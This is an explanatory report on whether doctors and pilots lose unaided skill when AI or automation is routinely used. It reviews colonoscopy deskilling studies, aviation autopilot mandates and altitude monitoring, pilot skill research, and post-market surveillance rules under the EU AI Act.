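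Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The equipment automatically switched the AI on for some dates and off for others. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with those from AI-off days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, while doctors got used to the software. The 19 endoscopists averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

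Before the doctors began using AI, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' sex, age group and alarm symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

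If the usual relationship with cancer risk held, a lasting fall of six points would mean roughly a fifth more cancers later. But doctors still found about six advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, per 100 examinations. They may mainly have missed small growths that matter less, though the confidence interval includes a fall of nearly half in the number of advanced adenomas found.

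The study was possible only because the trial kept switching the AI off. On AI days in the same three months, the doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of patients. If the AI had been on every day, the centres would have had only that figure and could not have known that the same doctors now found fewer adenomas without it. A centre that started keeping records after the AI arrived would have compared 25.3% with AI to 22.4% without it and wrongly credited the AI with an improvement, although both figures were below the original 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in earlier randomised trials, if the doctors in the control groups had also been working with it.

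### Other explanations for the fall

The mix of patients may have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists who had symptoms or other reasons for an examination. The median age fell from 62 to 59. Doctors in the study found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but in only 14.8% of younger ones, so a ten-point drop in the share of older patients would lower the detection rate by about two points with no change in skill. The researchers adjusted for age, but only by dividing patients into these two groups. However, the share of men rose, which should have increased detection.

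Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points to workload instead. The centres carried out 795 colonoscopies in the period before AI and 1,382 in the period after, counting those done with and without AI. Hurried doctors may miss more. But these counts exclude screening colonoscopies, which the suspension stopped, so the doctors' total workload may have risen by much less. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to settle the question.

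The fall was also very uneven. The published counts give these rates for unaided procedures:

| Centre | Before AI | After AI arrived | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. This could explain why rates fell furthest at the two best centres, but it is a poor explanation for the average fall, because nobody chose the centres for their high rates. Still, the result depends heavily on Centre 3. Without it, the fall is 4.5 points and the confidence interval just includes zero, although dropping the most extreme centre is bound to make the effect look smaller.

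The rate on AI days seems a more important clue. A meta-analysis of 20 trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite found that AI raises detection by about eight percentage points, so one might have expected about 36% on those days. The actual rate was 25.3%, lower than the unaided rate before AI, though this difference could be due to chance. Either the AI helped much less than in the trials, or something else, such as different patients or hurried work, was reducing detection on all days.

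Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost skill. The analysis includes 734 AI-assisted procedures, or about 39 per doctor, and it would be surprising if people with decades of experience lost a skill that quickly. They knew when the AI was off, and may have searched less actively out of habit or made less effort. In an earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues, endoscopists' eyes travelled less over the image when they used AI. The Polish doctors switched between AI days and unaided days, so the study cannot show whether they would have recovered after a few weeks without AI.

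Budzyń and colleagues called their study hypothesis-generating when they replied to letters about it in December 2025. In one of these letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may be reallocating their skill. If the AI reliably points out polyps, doctors can concentrate on exposing the bowel's whole surface and deciding what to do about each growth. This is a reasonable use of their attention while the AI works, but it would not help a patient examined when the AI isn't working.

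### The Norwegian trial

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and aimed for at least 100 procedures in each phase. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and seven were inexperienced, with 100 to 1,000. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

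| | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after vs before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The AI clearly helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's unaided results changed significantly afterwards, so Pedersen and colleagues report no sign that skills improved or declined.

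The confidence intervals do not rule out a moderate loss. An odds ratio of 0.76 for the experienced doctors would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, and 0.79 for the inexperienced doctors would mean a fall from 31.9% to about 27%. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence against a loss as large as the Polish estimate, but not against a loss half as large.

The inexperienced doctors' apparent rise from 31.9% to 36.3% is misleading, because the four who had found more polyps from the start did most of the procedures in the final phase. Those four barely changed, going from 37.5% to 38.8%. The other three did only 56 procedures between them after the AI was gone. Their rate fell from 24.7% to 17.9%, but 56 procedures are far too few to show whether they had got worse. The odds ratio of 1.03 is so close to 1 because it allows for differences between doctors.

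The fixed order of the phases is a more serious problem. The inexperienced doctors did their pre-AI procedures, on average, about seven months after joining the trial, and their post-AI procedures about 24 months after joining. They would normally have improved over those 17 months, which could hide a loss of skill caused by the AI. A group of trainees who never had AI would have shown how much improvement to expect.

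The patients also changed in the last phase. They were older, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, which was associated with much lower polyp detection in this trial. Both changes should have made it easier to find a polyp, but the odds ratios for the period after the AI was removed do not adjust for them.

Pedersen and colleagues also found that three of the six experienced doctors got worse and three improved. These counts are very weak evidence of whether skill changed, because with 100 procedures per phase, chance alone can easily move one doctor's rate by 12 points.

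### Why the results differ

| | Polish study | Norwegian trial |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | At least one adenoma, from pathology results | At least one polyp that the doctor judged to be 5 mm or larger |
| AI-assisted procedures per doctor | About 39 | About 181 (experienced) and 93 (inexperienced) |
| Unaided work after AI arrived | On days between AI days | After the AI phase had ended |
| Inflammatory bowel disease | Excluded | 13% of patients |
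| Chance of detecting a six-point fall | 75% | 89% (experienced) and 61% (inexperienced) |
| Chance of detecting a three-point fall | 25% | 34% (experienced) and 19% (inexperienced) |

The last two rows are calculated from the number of procedures and each group's starting rate. They are somewhat optimistic because they ignore differences in how individual doctors respond. Pedersen and colleagues had planned for 688 procedures per phase in each group to detect a change from 30% to 35%, but the formula for comparing two equal groups gives about 1,370.

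The studies may disagree less than they seem to. For experienced doctors, the difference between the odds ratios of 0.69 and 0.93 could be due to chance (p is about 0.07). The studies also measured different things. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm, which make up most of the extra detections from AI and probably most of what a doctor who had come to rely on it would miss. The Polish doctors found fewer adenomas but about as many advanced ones, so a loss confined to small growths would fit both results.

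Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI. If experienced doctors needed 20 procedures to get back into the habit, a lapse would barely show in an average over the 174 procedures each did in the last phase. Separate results for the first 20 procedures and the later ones would have been more useful, but would have required many more doctors.

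The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have relied much on the AI. It did not improve their detection, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. People who ignore a tool are unlikely to lose skill because of it, so the Norwegian results give little reassurance to a programme whose staff follow the AI closely.

A longer study is broadly consistent with the Norwegian one. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors for three years at a centre with AI in half of its examination rooms. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived kept improving in the rooms without it, and the others stayed about the same. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors took part, so the 2,356 unaided procedures in the analysis average only about 44 each. All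 of the doctors also used AI. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues accept that this makes it hard to separate the AI's direct effect from what doctors learned by using it. Three years of ordinary experience could also have hidden a loss of skill.

### Doctors who learn with AI

Trainees are a harder case because they may have no earlier skill to measure. An editorial described in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warns that AI could hide a trainee's lack of skill until the AI is removed.

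The most direct evidence is encouraging but very limited. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three without it. Each had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. In their first 1,000 unaided procedures after training, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, perhaps because they had learned from frequent alerts to look carefully.

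The difference across 6,000 patients is much too large to come from chance variation among patients. It could still come from differences among the doctors, because there were only six and they were not randomly assigned to their training. Even if all three AI-trained doctors had outperformed all three of the others, chance alone would produce a split that complete, in one direction or the other, one time in ten.

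Training with AI in other procedures can also carry over to unaided work. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees practised stitching a kidney wound with a surgical robot, and AI showed some of them the path an expert would take. The researchers turned the guidance off for three test sessions, and the trainees who had practised with it still did better than the others. The result may not apply to detection, because that AI was designed to teach a movement, whereas colonoscopy AI takes over part of the search.

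Most trials of colonoscopy AI have not tested whether doctors keep their unaided skill. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* is a 2026 meta-analysis of five randomised trials with 3,158 patients. It concludes that trainees find more adenomas with AI, and it names their unaided performance after training with AI as the priority for future research.

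There is even less evidence elsewhere in medicine. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review for staff who carry out ultrasound scans, reports no direct evidence of skill loss among them. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* surveyed lung specialists about how much the risk worries them and did not measure their skill.

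### What a programme would need under a mandate

A programme that must use AI on every patient would first need permission to switch it off. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of routine work or simulation without AI, and separate audits of results with and without it. Choosing the dates at random would stop staff from moving difficult patients to AI days, and making each period last several days would show whether detection recovers. These periods would also give doctors practice, much as some pilots practise flying by hand, so doctors who are tested often will probably lose less skill.

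The outcome measure should not depend on the AI. The adenoma detection rate meets this condition as long as doctors send the polyps they remove to a pathologist. It would no longer do so if the programme let software decide which polyps were harmless enough to leave in place, because the pathologist would never see them. The programme should also count adenomas per patient, since a doctor who finds one adenoma and misses three gets the same credit under the detection rate as a doctor who finds all four. It should count serrated lesions, a flatter kind of growth that can also become cancer, separately because they are harder to see and the Polish study left them out.

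Finally, there have to be enough procedures. The formula for sizing a holdout also applies here. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%, a programme needs about

7.85 × (0.28 × 0.72 + 0.22 × 0.78) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 814

unaided procedures in each period. For a 90% chance it needs about 1,090. A fall from 28% to 25% would take about 3,400 per period. With a very large and recent record of unaided work from before the mandate, about 370 new procedures are enough to detect the six-point fall.

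A group of doctors can reach these numbers. If 20 doctors each do 400 colonoscopies a year and work without AI for a tenth of them, they produce 800 unaided procedures a year. One doctor would need 20 years to do as many, which is impractical. Differences in how doctors respond to AI would also increase the number of procedures needed, and including more doctors is better than collecting more procedures from a few.

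Doctors miss more adenomas when the AI is switched off. In the 44 randomised trials that Spadaccini and colleagues summarise, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. With that difference, 814 unaided procedures would leave about 65 patients with an adenoma that the AI would have helped to find. Most would be small, and studies of routine practice suggest a smaller benefit from AI, but the people running a programme would still have to justify missing them.

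A mandated programme could test endoscopists' unaided skill and still give patients most of the AI's benefit by having a second person watch the AI's output while the endoscopist works without seeing it. Spadaccini and colleagues describe a study by Sinonquel and colleagues that did this, and the AI added only 1.1 percentage points to the detection rate. In a mandated programme, the observer could point out a missed polyp after the endoscopist had moved past it, so that the patient benefited and the programme still recorded what the doctor had found alone. This might satisfy a law that requires AI for every patient. However, it requires an extra person in the room, and endoscopists may search less carefully if they know someone is checking.

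The programme has to start recording doctors' unaided performance before AI use becomes compulsory. Otherwise it can measure any decline after the record starts, but not what doctors lost in the first months of the mandate. Doctors who trained with AI from the start will have no such record, so the programme would have to judge them against a fixed standard, such as the 25% minimum. For a doctor whose true rate is exactly 25%, an estimate from 200 unaided procedures would still be uncertain by six percentage points either way.

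## What aviation does where the autopilot is required

Airlines routinely judge pilots against a fixed standard because too few work without an autopilot to form a comparison group. Some kinds of flying require automation, so regulators and airlines have long experience of checking both the required machine and the people who may have to take over from it.

### Where the rules require automation

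Aircraft cruising between 29,000 and 41,000 feet can pass 1,000 feet above or below one another, though controllers used to keep them 2,000 feet apart. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls this band reduced vertical separation minimum (RVSM) airspace in *Authorization of Aircraft and Operators for Flight in Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum* (2019). To be approved to fly there, an aircraft needs two independent systems for measuring altitude and at least one automatic system that can hold altitude to within 65 feet, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the US regulation.

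Strictly, this rule is about equipment. The duty to use the autopilot comes from airlines' operating procedures, which require pilots to hold altitude with it in this airspace, as the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) notes. Pilots may disengage the autopilot when they have to, for example in turbulence. If it fails, they tell the controller, who can leave more room around the aircraft.

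Automatic landing is compulsory for most airliners in the lowest visibility. In these landings, which aviation authorities class as Category III, the crew can see less than 300 metres along the runway and either decides whether to land when less than 100 feet above it or has no set decision height. Some aircraft instead let a pilot land by hand while following guidance projected onto a transparent screen. Without either system, the crew has to wait or fly to another airport. Nobody would attempt an unaided landing in thick fog, so a baseline of such landings would be pointless.

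Elsewhere, the choice belongs mostly to airlines and pilots. An FAA official told the Office of Inspector General that requiring automation in general would be unrealistic, because aircraft differ so much in what they can do. For many modern arrival and departure routes, the FAA requires a working flight management computer, which stores the route and steers the aircraft along it, but lets each airline decide how its pilots use it. The FAA also forbids using the autopilot in the first 500 feet after takeoff, unless the aircraft's manual gives a lower figure that the FAA has approved, so practically every flight begins with some flying by hand.

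Airline policy can still make automation nearly universal. Of nine airlines the auditors visited, two discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One told pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments, and its managers admitted that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments. An airline can reverse such a policy much more easily than a regulator can go back to 2,000 feet of separation.

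### Measuring an aircraft's true height

An altimeter calculates altitude from the pressure of the outside air. If it is 300 feet wrong, the pilot reads the wrong altitude and the autopilot keeps the aircraft 300 feet from where it should be. The transponder, a radio that reports the aircraft's altitude to air traffic control, sends the same wrong figure. Comparing the three would not reveal the error, because they all rely on the same measurement.

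A 2025 paper for a regional meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), *ASE Case Studies Highlighting the Importance of Compliance with the LTHM Requirement*, calls the gap between displayed and actual altitude the altimetry system error (ASE). Nobody on board can see this error in normal flight, so authorities measure it from outside the aircraft. Andrew Lewis of EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, describes the traditional method in *EUR RMA HMU Infrastructure and ASE Examples* (2016).

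1. Five receivers on the ground pick up the signals from an aircraft's transponder. The signals reach each receiver at a slightly different time.
2. A computer uses the time differences to calculate the aircraft's position in three dimensions, once a second. The receivers' clocks are accurate to about 5 billionths of a second, in which a radio signal travels 1.5 metres.
3. The computer uses weather data to work out how high the aircraft's assigned level really is that day, because levels of equal air pressure rise and fall with the weather.
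4. The difference between the aircraft's measured height and the height of its assigned level is the total vertical error. Part of this may simply be the autopilot or pilot straying from the assigned level, which the transponder reports. The rest comes from the altimeter:

altimetry system error = total vertical error − reported deviation from the assigned level.

Suppose a controller assigns an aircraft to 35,000 feet and its transponder reports 35,020. If the ground station finds the aircraft 220 feet above its assigned level, the autopilot accounts for 20 feet of the error and the altimeter for 200. The crew doesn't have to do anything, and one station can follow 400 aircraft at a time. Bad weather data or a sudden manoeuvre can produce a false reading, so EUROCONTROL's staff check every large error by hand.

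International rules require each airline to have at least two aircraft of each type group monitored every two years or 1,000 flight hours, whichever is longer, according to Airservices Australia, the country's air traffic agency. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year reaches 1,000 hours in four months, so its interval is two years. A business jet that flies 300 hours a year can go more than three years between checks. The FAA (2022) requires operators of unusual types with no group approval to have every aircraft monitored.

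The tolerance is 245 feet in either direction. *Maintaining Aircraft for RVSM Operations in 2026*, by the US maintenance company Duncan Aviation, gives a limit of 200 feet for the American procedure that lets suitably equipped aircraft enter the airspace without applying for a separate letter of authorisation.

Checking two aircraft per type is a reasonable way to find a fault that affects the whole type. It would often miss a fault in a single aircraft, and several of the cases that ICAO describes are of this kind:

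- A business jet had an error of 500 feet after somebody fitted an external part to its fuselage without checking how the part affected the altimeter. A ground station happened to measure it as it crossed Europe.
- Another aircraft had an error of 900 feet, nearly the whole separation between levels. A switch that selects the source of air pressure was in the wrong position, probably since maintenance work before the flight.
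- A third aircraft repeatedly showed errors of between 206 and 338 feet in flight, although it had passed its calibration checks on the ground. Worn probes and slight changes in the shape of its skin contributed.

The business jet's case resembles that of the Scottish screening service whose X-ray machines received new software. In both cases the measuring system was unchanged, but a change to something next to it made its output wrong.

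Drift can also be slow. Lewis shows that the error in one operator's aircraft of a single type moved from −70 feet in 2001 to −161 feet in 2010, or about 10 feet a year. No pilot would notice this, and a single check in any of those years would have found the aircraft within tolerance. Only the series of measurements shows that they were likely to reach the limit before 2020. When EUROCONTROL's monitors saw worrying readings from two British Airways aircraft in August 2008, they opened an investigation and closed it 16 weeks later.

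EUROCONTROL is replacing the ground stations, which are more than 20 years old and hard to maintain. It planned to close two of its three stations by the end of 2026, according to Lewis's later presentation, *Developments in Aircraft RVSM Height Monitoring in Europe* (2025). The new system relies on aircraft broadcasting their positions, which they determine by satellite navigation. The FAA's *Executive Summary* (2025) of a technical meeting reports that the United States already calculates altimeter errors from such broadcasts.

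The new method is a little less independent because equipment on the aircraft now measures true height. That equipment uses satellite navigation, not air pressure, so a blocked or worn pressure probe would not affect it. Interference with satellite signals would, and EUROCONTROL uses the same network of receivers to watch for that. EUROCONTROL also ran the old and new methods side by side on 4,883 flight tracks over two days, and 85% of the paired results were within 25 feet of each other, a tenth of the tolerance. Moscow's monitors had no such overlap when they replaced the expert who scored their mammography software.

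Height monitoring provides an independent baseline without human judgement. A pilot looking out of the window at 35,000 feet could not judge height to within 245 feet, so a human baseline would be useless. The check works because its errors have a different source from the altimeter's. Each result from the ground stations costs less than €1. Height monitoring measures only absolute performance, so it can show that an aircraft is flying 300 feet too low, but not whether a pilot would hold altitude better than the autopilot. Regulators hardly need to know that, because a faulty altimeter can be repaired. When a screening programme's software gets worse, there may be no such repair, in which case those running the programme need to know what people would have found.

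### Which flying skills fade

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines in a simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying. Eleven said they at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to stay in practice, but only two did so without the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer. None practised navigating without the flight management computer.

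The pilots flew an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing with different amounts of automation. A second pilot working with the researchers did routine tasks on request but offered no help or advice. The researchers also secretly disabled the system that would have warned of instrument failures, then caused three.

| Task | Errors |
|---|---|
| Staying on course by hand during the arrival | 1 of 48 |
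| Keeping to assigned altitudes by hand during the arrival | 5 of 48 |
| Setting the final approach course from the chart | 4 of 16 |
| Identifying the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Flying the published heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |
| Keeping to the assigned altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 |

The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well. They had more trouble with the mental work of knowing where they were, what came next and which instrument to trust. Only one of the 16 navigated the whole sequence without an error. When one altimeter was faulty, all 16 remarked that something was wrong, but five did not compare it with the working altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their altitude.

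The good result for hand control is uncertain. Altitude errors during the arrival were more common by hand (5 of 48) than with the autopilot (1 of 48), and the study, with only 16 pilots, was too small to show whether this was chance. Casner and colleagues also had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group who had flown without automation. They infer that the mental skills had faded, partly because a 1971 experiment found the same pattern in pilots who had not flown for four months. Some of the 16 pilots may never have been good at diagnosing strange instrument readings. Those who said they practised this in their airline's training did no better than the others.

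The researchers also asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who closely follow what the computer is doing keep their skills. That is plausible, but easily distracted pilots might navigate worse even if they had never used a computer.

*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) was a larger study that measured manual flying more finely. It tested 126 randomly selected pilots from one European airline. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) gives more detail on the same pilots.

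| | Short-haul first officers | Short-haul captains | Long-haul first officers | Long-haul captains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 39 | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Average age | 30 | 43 | 36 | 50 |
| Average flight hours | 3,438 | 11,276 | 7,204 | 14,969 |
| Landings in the past 30 days | 16.1 | 16.6 | 2.4 | 3.5 |

Each pilot flew a ten-minute simulated approach to Munich in gusty wind and low cloud, with no autopilot or flight director. Two needles showed how far the aircraft was from the ideal path. In the most demanding part, between 1,000 and 270 feet, long-haul pilots strayed almost twice as far as short-haul pilots. The published averages imply about 0.29 dots on the instrument's scale for long-haul pilots and 0.15 for short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience or time since flight school. Long-haul first officers flew less accurately than short-haul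 first officers despite having twice as many flight hours.

This need not contradict Casner and colleagues, who counted an error on the approach path only when a needle reached the end of its scale, at least two dots from center. Nearly all the long-haul pilots would probably have passed by that measure, because their skill had weakened but not enough for such a coarse test to detect.

The study has the comparison group that Casner and colleagues lacked, but the short-haul pilots in that group also use autopilots. They get more practice because they take off and land more often, so the results are better evidence about lack of practice than about automation itself. The two groups also flew different aircraft, the Airbus A320 and the larger A340. Airbus designed these to handle alike, but Haslbeck and colleagues accept that some of the difference could come from the aircraft.

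Pilots' own opinions are a poor substitute for such tests. For *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) had 30 American airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres without automation. On a five-point scale where 4 met the FAA's standard, their average scores ranged from 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for takeoffs. Yet 80% of them had said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet.

### A sudden handover

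On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet when ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, leaving the crew to fly by hand at night with unreliable airspeed readings. The pilot at the controls raised the nose, the aircraft stalled, and less than five minutes later it hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

Casner and colleagues gave their 16 pilots a similar fault by blocking the system behind every airspeed reading. Fifteen of them flew close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning. Half resolved the problem after at most two warnings, but the others had between four and 13. These pilots were in an experiment and presumably expected something to go wrong, whereas the Air France crew had no notice.

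The accident happened at an altitude where pilots normally keep the autopilot on, so they get almost no practice at flying by hand there on routine flights and have to practise in a simulator instead. A rule that makes automation compulsory in one part of a job removes practice in that part, however much people practise elsewhere.

### What the regulator knew about manual flying

In January 2016 the Office of Inspector General concluded that the FAA could not determine how often airline pilots flew by hand, and had no adequate process for judging whether they could still do it well. FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but said nobody had checked this figure against data from the whole industry.

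The auditors chose nine airlines at random from 81. Airliners record when the autopilot is on, but only two of the nine airlines had analysed how much their pilots used it. None specified in its initial simulator programme how long pilots should practise flying by hand. The FAA required pilots to prove their skill in takeoffs, landings and emergencies, but allowed some automation during these tests. One pilot who examined others on the FAA's behalf told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can", to avoid mistakes while being graded.

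The auditors recommended that the FAA develop standards for judging whether pilots get enough practice. The FAA agreed, but said a training rule it issued in 2013 already dealt with this. The auditors left the recommendation open because the FAA had not explained how it knew the extra training would be enough.

The 2013 rule nevertheless changed pilot training. Since the 2019 compliance deadline, airlines have had to train pilots to fly arrivals and departures by hand, recover from a stall and cope with unreliable airspeed readings. The FAA's later guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), encourages airlines to let pilots fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and occasionally an entire flight. It warns that policies requiring too much automation may weaken pilots' skills. The FAA lists this guidance as active.

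The guidance advises against quotas for manual flying, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports the number. It leaves the decision to the captain on each flight. This is sensible for safety, since a quota might push a tired pilot to fly by hand in bad weather, but it gives inspectors no figure to check. The FAA recommends that airlines use flight data and test results to review their policies, but the guidance has no legal force, so an airline that never counts its hours of manual flying breaks no rule. Training has therefore improved more clearly than the regulator's knowledge of how much pilots fly by hand.

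### Simulator checks and flight recorders

A simulator check needs no comparison group because the right answer is known in advance. The examiner sets a task, such as an approach with one engine out, and the airline limits how far the pilot may stray from the correct speed, altitude and path. A pilot who stays within those limits passes, regardless of how other pilots perform. If the airline keeps the scores and repeats the same task each year, it can also see whether a pilot, or the whole workforce, is getting worse.

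Flight recorders can provide the same kind of measurement from ordinary flights. On an approach, radio beams mark the ideal path to the runway, so a computer can compare the aircraft's position with that path every second. An airline can pick out the stretches that pilots flew by hand and track the average deviation from the path over the years.

These records have a selection problem. The FAA advises pilots to consider weather, traffic and fatigue before they switch off the autopilot, so hand-flown approaches will tend to be the easy ones. If pilots who are losing confidence fly by hand only on the calmest days, the airline's average could improve while their skill declines. Software developers in METR's study similarly distorted its results by holding back the tasks they least wanted to do without AI. An airline can reduce the problem by comparing approaches flown in similar weather and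 by tracking how often each pilot flies by hand, as well as how accurately.

Simulator checks avoid this because the examiner chooses the task, but pilots usually know what is coming. The FAA concedes that many of the exercises are so familiar and repetitive that they may not measure a pilot's underlying skill. A good score on an engine failure, for example, may reflect only rehearsal. The Office of Inspector General cites a 2013 NASA study in which pilots faced abnormal events both in the predictable form common in airline training and in a less predictable one. The study concluded that what they had learned in training might not carry over to real flights.

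The FAA recommends adding unexpected scenarios, such as telling a pilot to fly a visual approach by hand from 20 miles out, without the flight director, automatic thrust or instructions from a controller. An airline could go further and draw each pilot's scenario at random from a large collection. Pilots would still know they were being tested, as British mammogram readers do in PERFORMS, but they could not rehearse the scenario beforehand.

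### How far the analogy with diagnosis goes

The most important difference is that pilots get feedback sooner than doctors. A pilot who drifts off the approach path sees a needle move within seconds, while a radiologist who misses a cancer may hear about it two years later or never. Pilots can therefore correct themselves while they practise, and an airline can score their unaided work from recordings without waiting for outcomes. Practice is probably worth less without feedback, so a hospital that turns its AI off for a few days should tell doctors as soon as possible what they missed.

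Airline pilots also have to take recurrent tests, usually at least once a year. Mammogram readers in the British screening programme are tested through PERFORMS, but many people who use AI at work have no regular test of what they can do without it. Pilots get some unaided practice even at airlines that favour automation, because they take off by hand and usually land by hand. If software is required on every mammogram, readers get no unaided practice unless they record a verdict before they see the software's result.

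The finding that pilots keep their hand-flying skills is not very reassuring for diagnosis, because reading a scan has little in common with steering. It is more like noticing that an instrument looks wrong and deciding what to believe, which the 747 pilots did badly. This is only an analogy, so direct evidence such as the colonoscopy studies should count for more.

Sudden handovers matter less in some kinds of medicine than in others. If the software that reads mammograms fails, the screening programme can set them aside for a day while it finds more human readers. An endoscopist whose AI fails mid-examination has to carry on alone, but a colonoscopy without AI is a normal procedure and much less dangerous than a stalled aircraft.

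Testing would be easier in radiology than in aviation. Even a very good simulator only approximates an aircraft and is expensive to run. A stored mammogram is the same image the reader would have seen in the clinic. Once biopsies or follow-up have established whether the patient had cancer, a screening service can show the image to hundreds of readers at little cost.

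## What post-market surveillance rules require

For medical software, the law makes the manufacturer responsible for most of the monitoring. This is called post-market surveillance, and it means tracking a product's safety and performance once people are using it. A manufacturer can comply fully without knowing whether its software has become worse than unaided people, because the usual comparison is with the software's own specification or past results.

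### The EU's AI Act

The European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale, and AI for other listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

The European Commission's *Article 72* gives the official text of the monitoring duty. The provider (usually the company that developed the system) must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. The purpose is to check that the system still meets the Act's own requirements on matters such as accuracy, robustness, bias and transparency.

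Article 72 does not require providers to compare their systems with unaided people. In the earlier example, clearer X-ray images raised unaided radiologists' sensitivity from 80% to 88%, while the software's stayed at 85%. A provider that had promised 85% could truthfully report that its product performed as promised. It could choose to investigate further, but it would need unaided readings from hospitals. Article 72 allows providers to use data from the organisations that deploy their systems, but does not require those organisations to collect such readings.

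In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the Act. The amending law came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the new timetable:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general starting date, which covers Article 72 |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, including a template |
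| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for the listed uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Article 72 has formally applied since August 2026, but the requirements its monitoring is meant to check do not apply to medical devices until 2028, so it has little practical effect on a mammography company until then.

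The Act originally gave the Commission power to impose a common template for monitoring plans. The amendment made the template voluntary so that providers could adapt their monitoring to their own organisations. The Commission could still include a question in it about current unaided performance, but providers could ignore it.

Software on the market before August 2028 stays outside the Act until its design changes significantly, unless it is intended for use by public authorities. If a company sold one copy before the deadline, later copies of the same model are exempt too. This weakens drift detection, because software's performance can change when its design doesn't. In Scotland, Mia's recall rate roughly tripled after an upgrade to the X-ray machines, although nobody had altered Mia.

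### Device rules in the EU, Britain and the United States

Makers of medical AI may include the AI Act's monitoring in the surveillance they already do under device law, and the Commission can relax the Act's duties where device law gives equivalent protection. Device law is therefore likely to remain more important than the Act for medical AI.

EU device law already requires manufacturers to collect, analyse and act on data about a device's safety, performance and quality throughout its life, according to *EU - Guidance on Post-Market Surveillance of Medical Devices*, by the testing company TÜV Rheinland. *MDCG outlines postmarket surveillance expectations under MDR/IVDR* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the Medical Device Coordination Group, which advises on this law, published new guidance on surveillance on 19 December 2025.

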